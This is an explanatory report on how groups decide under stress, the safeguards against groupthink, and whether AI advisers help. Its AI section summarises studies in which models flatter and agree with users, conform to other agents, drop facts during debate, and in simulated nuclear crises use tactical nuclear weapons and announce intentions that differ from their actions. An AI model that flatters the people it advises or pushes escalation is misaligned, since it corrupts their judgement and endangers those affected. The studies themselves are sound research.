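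Groups that were both cohesive and threatened scored 2.39 on average. Threatened groups that were not cohesive scored 3.87, and cohesive groups that were not threatened scored 3.4. Groups with neither condition did about as badly as those with both, at 2.32, perhaps because they had no reason to try. The difference between cohesive groups with and without the threat was not statistically significant, so the researchers ran another experiment using only cohesive groups. The threatened groups scored 2.17 and the others 3.66.

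The same experiment gave some threatened groups an excuse for doing badly. The researchers played them background music and said it would probably harm their performance, and a sign in view of the camera told the future audience about it too. An earlier trial had shown that the music made no difference. These groups did as well as the groups that faced no threat, scoring 3.68. They reported feeling just as threatened as the threatened groups without an excuse, so fear alone cannot explain the bad decisions. Turner and colleagues think the groups without an excuse were protecting their image. People who expect to fail sometimes handicap themselves so that they can blame something other than their ability, and a group that already has an excuse has no need to.

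Nobody hurried these groups, and in the second experiment the threatened groups took longer than the others, about 26 minutes against 20. Cohesion and threat together produced poor decisions, which is some of the best experimental evidence for Janis's theory. But members of these groups did not report more symptoms of groupthink, which Janis thought were how cohesion and threat led to poor decisions. They may not have noticed the symptoms, or something else may have caused the poor decisions.

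Threat can also harm a group's problem solving without making the group more cohesive. *Perceived Threat, Cohesion, and Group Problem Solving in Intergroup Conflict* studied 31 groups of male students in a simulated conflict over values and scarce resources. Groups whose sense of threat rose sharply became worse at solving problems, whether or not they also became more cohesive. But poor problem solving might instead have increased the sense of threat, since a group that is handling a conflict badly has good reason to feel more threatened.

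### What haste does to a discussion

In 1999 Janice Kelly and Steven Karau had groups of three choose which of two cholesterol drugs a company should sell. They told some groups to decide as quickly as possible and others to take as long as they needed. The combined facts favoured one drug, but the researchers varied what each member knew. When members already leaned towards the better drug, time pressure helped them choose it. When they leaned slightly towards the worse one, time pressure made them less likely to change their minds. When they leaned strongly towards the worse one, time pressure seemed to help, though this result was not statistically significant.

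Kelly and Karau's explanation is that time pressure makes people concentrate on whatever looks most important, which improves a decision if those facts matter and worsens it if they don't. But Bowman (2002), in *Effects of Time Pressure and Informational Access on Hidden Profile Solution*, notes that the groups felt little time pressure. The hurried groups also had to imagine reporting to the company's president, so the experiment combined time pressure with higher stakes.

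Bowman repeated the test with 118 groups and kept the stakes equal by offering every group a chance at the same cash prize for a correct answer. The hurried groups also had to answer quickly to qualify. The task was a hidden profile, and 87 per cent of members preferred the worse drug at the start. Some groups had to rely on memory, some kept their fact sheets, and some had sheets on which Bowman had underlined the facts that only one member knew. The table shows the percentage of groups that chose the better drug.

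| What members had during the discussion | Hurried | Unhurried |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memory only | 19 | 20 |
| Fact sheets | 23 | 45 |
| Fact sheets with unique facts underlined | 43 | 71 |

Overall, 16 of 60 hurried groups and 26 of 58 unhurried groups were right. The difference is statistically significant across all groups but not within any single row, so the separate percentages are rough. They still suggest that extra time helps only if members have written material to consult. Groups that relied on memory did no better with more time, and hurried groups with underlined sheets did about as well as unhurried groups with plain ones.

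In the doctoral dissertation *Group interaction and group decision-making*, Karau had also let members keep their fact sheets. Time pressure led to worse decisions only when members had strongly favoured the wrong drug at the start. This agrees with Bowman's result, so time pressure is probably most harmful when a group already agrees on a wrong choice. The hint of a benefit in the 1999 experiment now looks like chance or an effect of the higher stakes.

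Time pressure may also reduce the advantages of a diverse group. Kearney and colleagues (2022), in *Gender diversity and team performance under time pressure*, studied 142 teams of four. Mixed-gender teams can do well because their members exchange and examine more information, but when they felt short of time, members tended to withdraw from the team and much of that benefit disappeared. Time pressure did less harm to single-gender teams.

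### Why stress matters so little in the historical cases

These results seem to conflict with the comparisons of real decisions. Esser and others report that, in those comparisons, a stressful situation hardly predicted groupthink or poor deliberation. Both findings could be right, for several reasons.

Nearly all of the historical cases were crises, so comparing them shows only the effect of adding a little more stress to an already very stressful situation. Experiments can compare a threatened group with one under no threat. If most of the harm comes with the first serious threat, the historical comparisons would miss it.

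A single score for stress may also combine factors whose effects cancel out. If high stakes improved a group's deliberation by one point on some scale and fear for its reputation worsened it by one point, a group facing both would deliberate as well as one facing neither. Researchers could test this by scoring time pressure, stakes and threats to reputation separately, though historians would often struggle to judge how much a cabinet feared embarrassment.

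Time pressure in the laboratory is also very different from time pressure in government. Bowman's hurried groups talked for less than four minutes on average. Kennedy's advisers had almost a week to discuss the missiles in private, because the Soviet leaders did not know that the Americans had found them. Several days may be enough for a well-run group but not for a disorderly one. If so, how a leader organises the work would matter more than the deadline. *Folding Under Pressure or Rising to the Occasion?* (2014), a study of 111 project teams, supports this idea. Results did not steadily worsen as time pressure increased, and the effect of that pressure depended on how well the leader managed the team's time.

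### When a quick decision is right

*Time Pressure, Performance, and Productivity* (2012), a review of the research, concludes that time pressure generally impairs a group's performance, but distinguishes this from its productivity. In Bowman's experiment, the unhurried groups were right more often but talked for about 12 minutes, so the hurried groups reached roughly twice as many right answers per hour of discussion. Giving up accuracy for speed in this way would suit a committee with hundreds of small decisions to make, but not a president who has to decide once whether to invade.

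For a single decision, the group has to weigh the benefit of another day of discussion against the harm of delay. Suppose a group has a 60 per cent chance of choosing the better of two options today, 75 per cent tomorrow, 82 per cent the day after and 85 per cent the day after that. If the better option is worth 100 points more than the other, the three extra days add 15, 7 and 3 points. If each day of delay loses 5 points, the group should wait two days. If each day loses 20, it should decide now.

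If the stakes double and each day of delay still loses 5 points, the three extra days are worth 30, 14 and 6 points, so the group should wait all three. Higher stakes are therefore a reason to take longer, unless delay also becomes more harmful. People in a crisis easily confuse high stakes with urgency, because a grave decision feels urgent even when waiting would make nothing worse.

Sometimes delay is the greater danger. The first officers who hesitated to take over from their captains needed to act within seconds, and on a real flight more discussion would have killed everyone. Pilots can act that quickly because they have practised, and here the rigidity that Staw and colleagues described is useful. A group facing something new has no practised response, but it can sometimes take a quick, reversible step, as Kennedy did when he chose a blockade that left time for negotiation.

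A group can also ask what it would lose by waiting, especially when the person who names the deadline wants the plan to go ahead. In March 1961 the CIA told Kennedy that he could not put off the landing for long, because Guatemala wanted the exile brigade to leave and Castro would soon have Soviet jets. Both concerns were real, but taking a few more days to question the plan would probably have done much less harm than losing the brigade.

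## Which safeguards improve a group's decisions?

Janis ended his 1971 article with nine ways to prevent groupthink, many of which he had seen in the groups that developed the Marshall Plan and handled the missile crisis. Later research best supports including people who really disagree and collecting members' judgements before they talk. Most of the other safeguards have been tested weakly or not at all, and a leader who does not want them can defeat nearly all of them.

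### Janis's nine recommendations

Janis recommended that

- the leader asks every member to act as a critic, and accepts criticism of his own views;
- the people who give the group its task do not state their preferences at the start;
- the organisation sets up several groups under different leaders to work on the same question;
- members discuss the group's thinking with trusted colleagues in their own departments and report back;
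- outside experts attend the meetings in turn and challenge the core members;
- at least one member plays devil's advocate whenever the group compares options;
- the group spends a good block of time on a rival's warning signals and writes alternative accounts of the rival's intentions;
- the group sometimes splits into subgroups under different chairmen, then meets to settle the differences;
- after a provisional agreement, the group holds a "second-chance" meeting at which all members state their remaining doubts.

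Janis admitted that these steps had drawbacks. Open criticism could prolong the debate when a crisis required an immediate answer, and could leave people angry or dejected. If the leader held back his own view, the group might agree on something he could not accept, and a power struggle could follow. Bringing in outside groups made leaks more likely. Janis thought that inventive executives could probably avoid these problems, but according to Yale Alumni Magazine he also cautioned that the steps were hypothetical.

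Janis was right to be cautious about the safeguards he proposed, because he had drawn many of them from two decisions that he already knew had turned out well. None of the eleven laboratory studies that Esser reviewed tested parallel groups, second-chance meetings or a session on the rival's intentions.

### Assigned and genuine dissent

The devil's advocate is the best known of these safeguards. The practice dates from 1587, when the Catholic Church began having someone argue against each candidate for sainthood, as the psychologist Charlan Nemeth recounts in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

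In 1990 Charles Schwenk pooled the results of earlier experiments on devil's advocacy. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), he found that individuals who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than those who did not. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, cite the same review as evidence that the technique improves group decisions. They add that it also gives a discussion more structure, which could explain the improvement even if the disagreement had no effect.

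A devil's advocate also takes time. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate worked from better assumptions but took longer than groups using dialectical inquiry, in which the critic also proposes a rival plan.

Nemeth doubted that a group could get the benefits of dissent by asking someone to act it out. In her first experiment on this, people in groups of four discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should receive for pain and suffering. All of them favoured less than $150,000. The researchers sent the messages that participants read, and in some groups they had one supposed colleague argue for a much larger sum. Some participants believed the colleague meant this, while others believed the experimenter had asked the colleague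 to play devil's advocate.

Participants who faced a sincere dissenter had more thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who heard the same arguments from a devil's advocate thought of more reasons why their original view was right.

In a second experiment, published in 2001, Nemeth and colleagues found that a devil's advocate did no better when the others knew that she believed what she was arguing. People proposed more solutions, and more creative ones, only when the dissenter had spoken up without being asked. Nemeth suggests that people engage less with someone playing a part because they cannot hope to change that person's mind.

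These experiments measured thoughts and ideas, and a group with more ideas does not necessarily choose a better one. The participants also read scripted messages, while a real devil's advocate can keep pressing a point until somebody answers it. But a study with real discussions had a similar result. In *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already prefer, and a member who really preferred another option reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did.

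The 2006 study by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues is the strongest evidence on dissent because the researchers scored the decisions themselves. Groups of three students chose one of four pilots for an airline. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, while the others each had four good and six bad. Each student saw only part of this information, which made the best candidate look slightly worse than the rest. The researchers asked the students which candidate they preferred, then formed some groups whose members agreed and others whose members disagreed.

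When all three members preferred the same wrong candidate, 2 of 28 groups (7 per cent) chose the right one. When members disagreed but all preferred wrong candidates, 12 of 46 groups (26 per cent) chose correctly. When one of the disagreeing members preferred the right candidate, 26 of 42 groups (62 per cent) chose correctly, although that member did not have enough information to prove that the candidate was right. All 19 groups in which everyone had the full information chose correctly.

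Dissent helped even when the dissenter was wrong, because it made the group discuss the facts. Groups that disagreed mentioned 71 per cent of the information and talked for 26 minutes, while groups that agreed mentioned 54 per cent and talked for 15 minutes. One group that agreed chose its candidate without mentioning any facts. A lone dissenter helped about as much as a three-way split.

Stasser and Titus had found no such benefit in 1985 when they gave members facts that favoured different candidates. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues explain that the facts produced the intended disagreement in at most 15 of the 57 groups.

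The 2006 study still leaves some doubt about the largest effect. The researchers could not randomly assign students to prefer the right candidate, and the students who preferred that candidate on partial information may have been better judges. The students also knew that one candidate was clearly the best and that their task was to find out which. A cabinet can't be sure that one option is clearly the best, and its members may care more about winning the argument than about finding the best option.

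Leaders can seldom select advisers to ensure disagreement. They would have to know everyone's opinion in advance and be free to form a new group for each decision, which is not possible with a standing board or cabinet. Dissenters must also be willing to speak. In an experiment by Postmes, Spears and Cihangir (2001), groups with a norm of critical discussion did better on a hidden profile task. Citing this result, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues suggest that such a norm might partly replace real disagreement.

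Chester Bowles and Colonel Hawkins already had serious objections to the plan in 1961. Inviting both men to a meeting would probably have helped Kennedy more than asking a supporter of the plan to argue against it.

### When the leader speaks last or leaves the room

A leader who speaks first can worsen a group's decision even if nobody is afraid of him, because the others may reasonably treat his opinion as evidence. Suppose five people choose between two options, and each has a 70 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others. If they write down their answers separately, the majority will be right 84 per cent of the time. Now suppose the leader speaks first and each of the other four has an even chance of adopting his answer. The majority will be right only 73 per cent of the time, hardly more often than the leader alone.

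A leader who speaks last avoids this loss, and doing so takes almost no effort. The experiments on directive leaders support this practice only indirectly, because the leaders who held back their opinions also encouraged discussion, and either could have helped. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite a 1998 study by Larson, Foster-Fishman and Franz, in which participative leadership improved decisions when the leader's own information pointed to the wrong option. Leaders cannot know in advance when their information will mislead them, which is a reason to make speaking last a habit.

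A leader's silence does not help much if people already know what the leader wants, or think they do, as John Poindexter did in the Iran–Contra affair. For the same reason, subordinates may go on deferring to a leader who has left the room. Somebody else may enforce the leader's wishes, as Robert Kennedy did before the Bay of Pigs. And a leader who stays away hears only someone else's summary of the arguments.

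A leader who stays in the meeting can still make the discussion more open. Bang and Frith recommend giving everyone a fixed amount of time to speak and banning interruptions, since people tend to cut off members who bring something new. The chair should check early that members agree on what the problem is, or they may spend the meeting arguing over solutions to different problems.

### Accountability

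People may decide more carefully if they expect to answer for the result. In 1991 Kroon, 't Hart and van Kreveld had 140 Dutch students play prison administrators who had to make three decisions after a riot. Some expected to account for the decisions individually, some as a group, and some not at all. Esser reports that accountable groups found it harder to agree, shared influence more equally, and took fewer risks. Individual accountability had a stronger effect than group accountability.

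The accountable groups also made better decisions, judged by how closely they matched two experts' answers. But only one person did the rating, so nobody could check how reliable it was. A follow-up in 1992, in which groups ranked business school applicants, found similar effects on discussion among men but not among women.

Kroon and colleagues argued that accountability helps when members want to escape a painful choice, because members then find it harder to hide behind the group. They did not expect it to restrain a group in the state of collective over-optimism that 't Hart had described, because people who are sure of success look forward to being credited with it. The researchers' experiment created only the first situation, so it did not test this prediction. The prediction is plausible, however, and if it is correct, accountability would not protect groups that see a great opportunity.

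Accountability can also do harm. Bang and Frith note that people who must justify themselves may move towards the majority's opinion, or waste time defending what they have already said. In the experiments by Turner and colleagues, a threat to the group's reputation, which is a kind of accountability, led close-knit groups to make worse decisions.

How people expect to be judged may explain the difference. In a 1999 review, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability encourages balanced thinking mainly when people know about it before they make up their minds, do not know what their audience wants to hear, and expect to be asked how they reached the decision. People who fear embarrassment over a bad result have more reason to protect themselves.

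### Voting rules

A group that must be unanimous has a reason to pressure its last doubters. In 1993 Tatsuya Kameda and Shinkichi Sugimori studied groups deciding whether to continue a failing policy that had at first looked attractive. According to Esser, groups that had to be unanimous made worse decisions than groups that used majority rule. One possible reason is that members who have worked hard to win one another over are reluctant to reopen the question.

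Unanimity also lets a single dissenter keep a discussion going. The groups in the 2006 pilot experiment had to be unanimous, and many benefited from disagreement. Studies of mock juries have also found that juries discuss the evidence more thoroughly when they must be unanimous than when they can outvote a minority. Unanimity may therefore help a group examine a new question but make it harder to reverse a decision it has already made. One experiment on failing policies is too little evidence to prefer majority rule in general, and neither rule matters much where the leader decides alone after listening to advice.

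### Separate judgements and parallel groups

Members copy fewer of one another's errors if they write down their opinions before they talk. When ten members' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of their estimates is only about as accurate as the average of 1.8 independent estimates. If writing the estimates down before the meeting reduces the correlation to 0.2, that number rises to about 3.6.

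In the 1950s, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed a formal version of this called the Delphi method. Members privately write down their opinions and reasons, a moderator circulates an anonymous summary, and members revise their answers. They repeat this until they agree or reach a stopping point set in advance. Bang and Frith report that the method has produced better decisions than ordinary discussion on a variety of tasks. But anonymity also hides which members make no effort or push their own interests.

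Written judgements work better when they give probabilities as numbers. In 1951 a CIA estimate called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When a State Department official asked what that meant, Sherman Kent of the CIA asked the colleagues who had worked on the estimate what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent, a disagreement they hadn't noticed when they agreed on the wording.

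Parallel groups discuss the same decision separately, so that one forceful leader or an early lucky argument cannot mislead everyone. Suppose that each of two groups has a 30 per cent chance of choosing the worse of two options. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong only 9 per cent of the time. They will disagree 42 per cent of the time, and the leader can then see that the question is still open.

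The benefit is much smaller if both groups rely on the same information. Suppose that bad intelligence misleads both groups in 20 per cent of cases, and that otherwise each has an independent 12.5 per cent chance of error. Each group is still wrong 30 per cent of the time, but they are now wrong together 21 per cent of the time. Parallel groups therefore need separate sources as well as separate leaders.

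A second-chance meeting does less to make members' errors independent, because the same people return with the same information. It may still bring out doubts that members have kept to themselves, since everyone is expected to voice some, but it will achieve less if they have come to believe in the plan. Faulmüller and colleagues found that early preferences are hard to change, so collecting opinions before the first meeting is probably more useful than holding another meeting at the end.

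### Forecasting teams

A tournament that IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, began in 2011 provides the best evidence that teams can judge uncertain events well. Five university research groups competed to predict world events, and the organisers scored each forecast by the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened. A forecast of 80 per cent received a penalty of 0.04 points if the event occurred and 0.64 if it did not.

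*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Barbara Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes the methods of the group that won the tournament. The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in online teams, and trained some of them in reasoning about probability. Both teamwork and training made forecasts more accurate. After the first year, the researchers put the top 2 per cent of forecasters into elite teams, which did better still, though part of that success must come from having selected the best forecasters.

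Random assignment makes this experiment much stronger evidence than case studies of presidents, and the participants predicted real events over many months. The teams combined several safeguards, and no member could dismiss another. Members discussed their reasons, but each entered a separate forecast, and the scores soon showed them who had been right.

A group in a crisis lacks most of these advantages. It may face that kind of decision only once and never learn where the alternative would have led. It also has to decide what it wants, and forecasting scores can't settle that. But it can ask people to forecast parts of the problem. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, Kennedy could have asked several people to write down separately the chance that the landing would set off an uprising, or that the brigade could reach the mountains.

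### Secrecy and unwilling leaders

Secrecy rules out safeguards that depend on outsiders, as when the CIA kept the Bay of Pigs plan from its own analysts. Members can still easily write down their judgements privately, and the leader can stay silent, because neither safeguard requires extra people.

Safeguards are harder to maintain when the leader doesn't want them. He can choose not to invite a dissenter, appoint a devil's advocate who won't seriously challenge him, or announce his decision before anyone has written anything down. The safeguards most likely to survive are those that somebody else controls, such as a board's voting rules, an outside body with the right to question members, or a rival group in another institution. The ratings below are rough judgements, and several rest on very few studies.

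| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Evidence | Time needed | Survives secrecy? | Survives an unwilling leader? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Members who really disagree | Early agreement, unmentioned facts | Good, from experiments | Noticeably longer discussion | Yes, if they are already inside | No, he can exclude them |
| Devil's advocate | Nobody attacks the plan | Mixed, and weaker than real dissent | Somewhat longer discussion | Yes | In form only |
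| Leader speaks last or leaves | Deference to the leader | Fair for open leadership, little for either step alone | Almost none | Yes | No |
| Outside experts | Insulation | Fair, mainly from historical cases | Hours to days | Poorly | No |
| Individual accountability | Hiding behind the group | Limited, and doubtful for over-optimistic groups | Little | Partly, if someone can inspect the records later | Yes, if outsiders enforce it |
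| Majority rule instead of unanimity | Sticking to a failing policy | Weak | Saves time | Yes | Only if the vote binds him |
| Separate written judgements | Copying one another's errors | Good | Minutes to hours | Yes | Partly, he can ignore them |
| Parallel groups | Errors from one leader or discussion | Sound in theory, little tested | Days, but at the same time | Poorly | Only if another institution runs them |
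| Second-chance meeting | Unspoken doubts | Little tested | Hours to a day | Yes | No |
| Scored forecasting teams | Misjudged odds | Strong for forecasts, not for whole decisions | Days, plus earlier practice | Partly, with cleared members | Partly, he can ignore them |

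## Do AI advisers improve a group's judgement?

A group that led in AI would have the best AI advice available, which might correct several of the faults described so far. An AI system can read every memorandum and bring up a fact that only one member knows. It can criticise a plan within minutes, and it has no career to lose by contradicting the leader. Before the Bay of Pigs landing, such a system could have pointed out that the CIA's count of Cuban rebels had roughly tripled in a month, but only if the planners had given it the agency's papers.

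The two main worries are that an AI adviser may flatter the people it advises and that, if every member consults the same system, they may all adopt its mistakes. Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024), in *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, describe a workshop at which experts discussed an imaginary Chinese blockade of Taiwan. The workshop suggested that an AI adviser could widen the range of options and challenge the preferred one. But one expert compared its presence to having Henry Kissinger at the table, since people might hesitate to contradict it. When offered a hypothetical AI assistant, the experts wanted to know how it reached its recommendations rather than simply deferring to it. Finding out would have taken time in a real crisis.

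### An AI system as the dissenter

*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI critic with 96 people in South Korea. Each of the 24 groups had three "seniors" and one "junior", whose bonus supposedly depended on the seniors. The groups had 20 minutes to choose a team leader or a contractor by text chat. The instructions steered the seniors towards a safe option and the junior towards a bold one.

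Every group did one task without AI and one with GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024. In half the groups, the model posted a counterargument after every eight messages. In the other half, the junior could also send the model private objections, which the model reworded and posted as its own. The seniors did not know about this channel.

Juniors liked the plain counterarguments, rating the overall experience 4.92 out of 7, against 3.79 without AI. Juniors with the private channel rated the experience only 2.92 and felt less safe disagreeing than they did without AI. Some had watched the seniors dismiss their ideas because the ideas seemed to come from a machine. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it."

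The final decisions matched the seniors' preferences about 80 per cent of the time. The AI critic improved the juniors' experience, but there is little sign that it changed the groups' decisions. The tasks had no right answer, so the experiment could not measure whether the decisions improved. It was also small, with only 12 juniors using each version. A stronger model might produce better arguments, but some seniors discounted the messages because of where they came from, much as people tend to discount a human devil's advocate. Executives who had built the system might respect it more than these seniors did, in which case the Kissinger problem would be more likely than this kind of discounting.

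### Flattery and confidence

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions and measured how readily each version agreed with users. In one test, the ordinary version agreed with users' stated views 72 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for a version instructed to put accuracy first. When a simulated user kept pressing for a different answer, the accuracy-first version was right 82 per cent of the time, the ordinary version 60 per cent, and a version instructed to flatter heavily 9 per cent.

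About 400 people then used one of the versions to discuss public policy or get comments on an email. They found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. It did not change people's opinions more often, but those who discussed policy with it were more likely to lose confidence in their views than those who used the ordinary version.

Advice that favours a person's existing view can still improve their judgement. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked 1,500 people to make decisions such as investing money, forecasting share prices or sharing a sum with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a language model before making it. The ordinary model offered 63 per cent more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Even so, people who used it moved away from their first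 leanings on average, and their accuracy on questions with a right answer rose by 0.12 standard deviations. Most of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had predicted that the model would push people further towards their first leanings.

A more flattering version of the model weakened this benefit but did not leave people more polarised than those who had no AI advice. That comparison with unaided decisions is the study's main strength. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering system became less willing to repair the relationship than people whose system did not flatter, but this second study had no comparison group without AI advice.

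The ordinary model in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment also made people more confident, by 0.14 standard deviations on questions with a right answer and 0.12 on matters of preference. Greater confidence may be reasonable if they learned something, but it could also make a leader who consulted the system before a group discussion harder to contradict. None of these experiments tested that, and their participants had much less invested in their initial leanings than a president or chief executive has in a favoured plan.

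AI models do not always support a superior's plan. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025), a model acted as adviser to a vice-president who proposed putting more money into an investment that had gone badly. The model did not support the plan in any of 500 trials. But the scenario resembles a well-known management experiment, so the model may have recognised it.

### What happens when AI agents deliberate

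A group could also ask several AI agents to debate a question and report their conclusion. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how much information survives such a debate. They broke the background to each issue into short facts, gave each agent some of the facts and a starting position, and let the agents discuss the issue for three rounds. After each round, they checked which of the important facts still appeared in at least one agent's message. They also measured how evenly the agents were split between yes and no.

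The agents lost facts as their views converged. With GPT-4.1, up to 72 per cent of the important facts about news issues were missing by the third round. Newer models did better. On the same issues, Gemini 3 lost 35 to 38 per cent and Qwen 3.5 lost 28 to 30 per cent. On moral dilemmas, both lost less than a quarter.

A fact that no agent repeats in the last round is still in the transcript, so these figures partly measure how much the agents summarise. Silences in the ExComm recordings are hard to interpret for the same reason. Leaving out such a fact would matter most to executives who read only the agents' conclusion, as people in a hurry probably would.

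*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) measured conformity directly by showing a model the same wrong answer from seven supposed participants and counting how often it gave up its own answer for theirs. Across 12 models with downloadable weights, this happened 13.3 per cent of the time when the prompt did not mention groups, 16.7 per cent when the others were described as members of the model's own group, and 7.6 per cent when they were described as members of another. The corresponding figures for people, in a 1990 experiment by Dominic Abrams and colleagues, were 32, 58 and 8 per cent. Even a meaningless label such as "Group Blue" affected how often the models conformed.

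The models conformed less than people, but a dissenter helped them less. In Solomon Asch's experiments, one ally who gave the right answer greatly reduced conformity. For the models, an ally from the majority's own group made almost no difference. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, conformity fell to 6.7 per cent without group labels, and most of the labels' effect disappeared. The strongest current models usually reason this way on hard questions, so the figures for immediate answers probably overstate the problem for them.

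AI models in a group sometimes change their answers for reasons other than conformity. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, had five copies of GPT-4o answer exam questions. On questions where the copies disagreed, 37 per cent of answers changed when the researchers simply asked each copy to reconsider. Of the remaining answers, 29 per cent switched to another copy's once the model saw the others' answers. These switches corrected slightly more errors than they introduced, so a high rate of conformity does not by itself show that discussion did harm.

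Tak, Misu and colleagues (2026), in *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus*, compared AI groups with 500 human groups on a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. The AI agents followed the majority more often than people did and settled on an answer earlier. They were also less likely to bring up a card that only one of them had chosen at the start. But their results were not worse. Human groups raised their average score from 0.59 to 0.71, and groups of one AI model raised theirs from 0.73 to 0.85. When only one member began with the right answer, the group's final average fell below that member's initial score in about half of the AI groups and in 53 to 79 per cent of the human ones. All four AI models were small, and much weaker than those a leading company would use.

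*Phantom Consensus* (Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues, 2026) describes the most useful of these experiments for a group choosing safeguards. Four copies of a model judged a case separately, then read vague comments hinting that the other copies favoured a different decision. The accuracy of Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of the newer models tested, fell from 78 to 61 per cent. When the researchers showed each copy what the others had privately decided, accuracy returned to 78 per cent. Most of the nine models recovered similarly, which supports recording separate judgements before a discussion begins.

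### Advice in a simulated crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), language models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 to 86 per cent of its games. No model ever chose any of the eight kinds of concession available.

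Deadlines seemed to have a large effect. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. But the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so Payne could not isolate the effect of time pressure.

The goals given to the models may also matter. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes three test games in which AI players avoided nuclear war until the designers told one side to settle a border dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each game only a few times. They also let the players write their own moves, whereas Payne's players chose from a menu, so they cannot say which difference mattered.

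Earlier comparisons between AI models and people also had conflicting results. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared models with 107 national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and Payne reports that the models were significantly more aggressive. In a simulated conflict over Taiwan, described in *Artificial Instinct*, a report from NSI at George Mason University, the humans escalated while the AI played defensively.

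*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as advisers rather than as players trying to win a game, asking them to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers, but recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent. These low rates do not contradict Payne's, because a long game gives a model many more chances to escalate.

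The advice was also unstable. When Jensen and colleagues asked an escalation question five times, all five answers agreed only 43 per cent of the time. Three of the models recommended nuclear threats or strikes 4 to 8 percentage points more often when the prompt included added sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) varied only the language of the prompt. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

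A leader can therefore influence the advice by how they word the question. Asking how to win before Friday may produce a more aggressive plan than asking what the options are, and colleagues who see only the answer may think it is impartial. These studies did not test whether human decision-makers followed the advice, so it is unknown how far this would sway a real group.

### Why ten copies are not ten advisers

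League and Dawson argue that running the same model many times does not remove its bias, just as weighing a steak a hundred times does not correct for the butcher's thumb on the scale.

Extra copies of a model add little accuracy when their errors are highly correlated. By the formula for correlated errors, the average of ten copies whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 is only as accurate as that of 1.1 independent advisers. Three advisers whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 are as accurate as about 2.1 independent ones. The true correlation will vary with the question, but Hao and colleagues also found that extra copies added little. One copy of GPT-4o answered 75.1 per cent of 4,900 exam questions correctly, and a majority vote of five copies answered 76.2 per cent. Letting the copies exchange their reasoning raised this to 77.4 per cent, but so did asking each copy to reconsider alone.

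Discussion among copies of a model can also change their advice in ways that a single copy's answer would not reveal. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) found that pairs or trios of the same model were more willing than a single copy to accept directly harming one person to help several. Every model tested showed this shift, though all six date from 2024 and 2025.

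Consulting a single AI model can make each member of a group more accurate but make the group's average estimate less accurate. Suppose that ten members' errors each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.2, so that the average of their estimates has a variance of 0.28. All of them then consult the same model, whose error also has a variance of 1 and is uncorrelated with theirs, and move halfway towards its answer. Each member's variance falls to 0.5, but the variance of the group's average rises to 0.32 because all ten estimates now contain the model's error. If the members had instead kept their original estimates and averaged in the model's answer as an eleventh, the variance would have fallen to 0.24.

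A much better model would reverse this result. If its variance were 0.25, moving halfway towards its answer would reduce the variance of the group's average to 0.13. A group therefore needs to know how accurate the model is on the kind of question it faces, but there is no track record to check when the decision is unprecedented.

### Making the advice more independent

The easiest precaution is for members to write down their own judgements before they see the model's answer. Someone other than the leader should ask the model, without mentioning which option the leader prefers, and everyone should be able to read both the question and the answer.

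Using models from different developers may help too. Tak and colleagues found that mixing models improved a group's average score only because the models began with different answers. A second model that gives the same answer adds little, especially since developers train their models on much of the same text. Giving the models separate information probably matters more, because ten different models that read the same false intelligence report could all repeat its error, as the analysts who relied on Curveball did.

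Chivvis and Kavanagh warn that a government department that builds an AI adviser may gain influence over the others, because the system could reflect its developers' assumptions. A company with a large lead in AI would have a similar problem, because the most capable adviser available would probably be a model its own staff had trained. On some questions, such as whether that model is safe to release, the group making the decision would have good reason to accept weaker advice from an outside model.

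## How have the leaders of AI companies decided under pressure?

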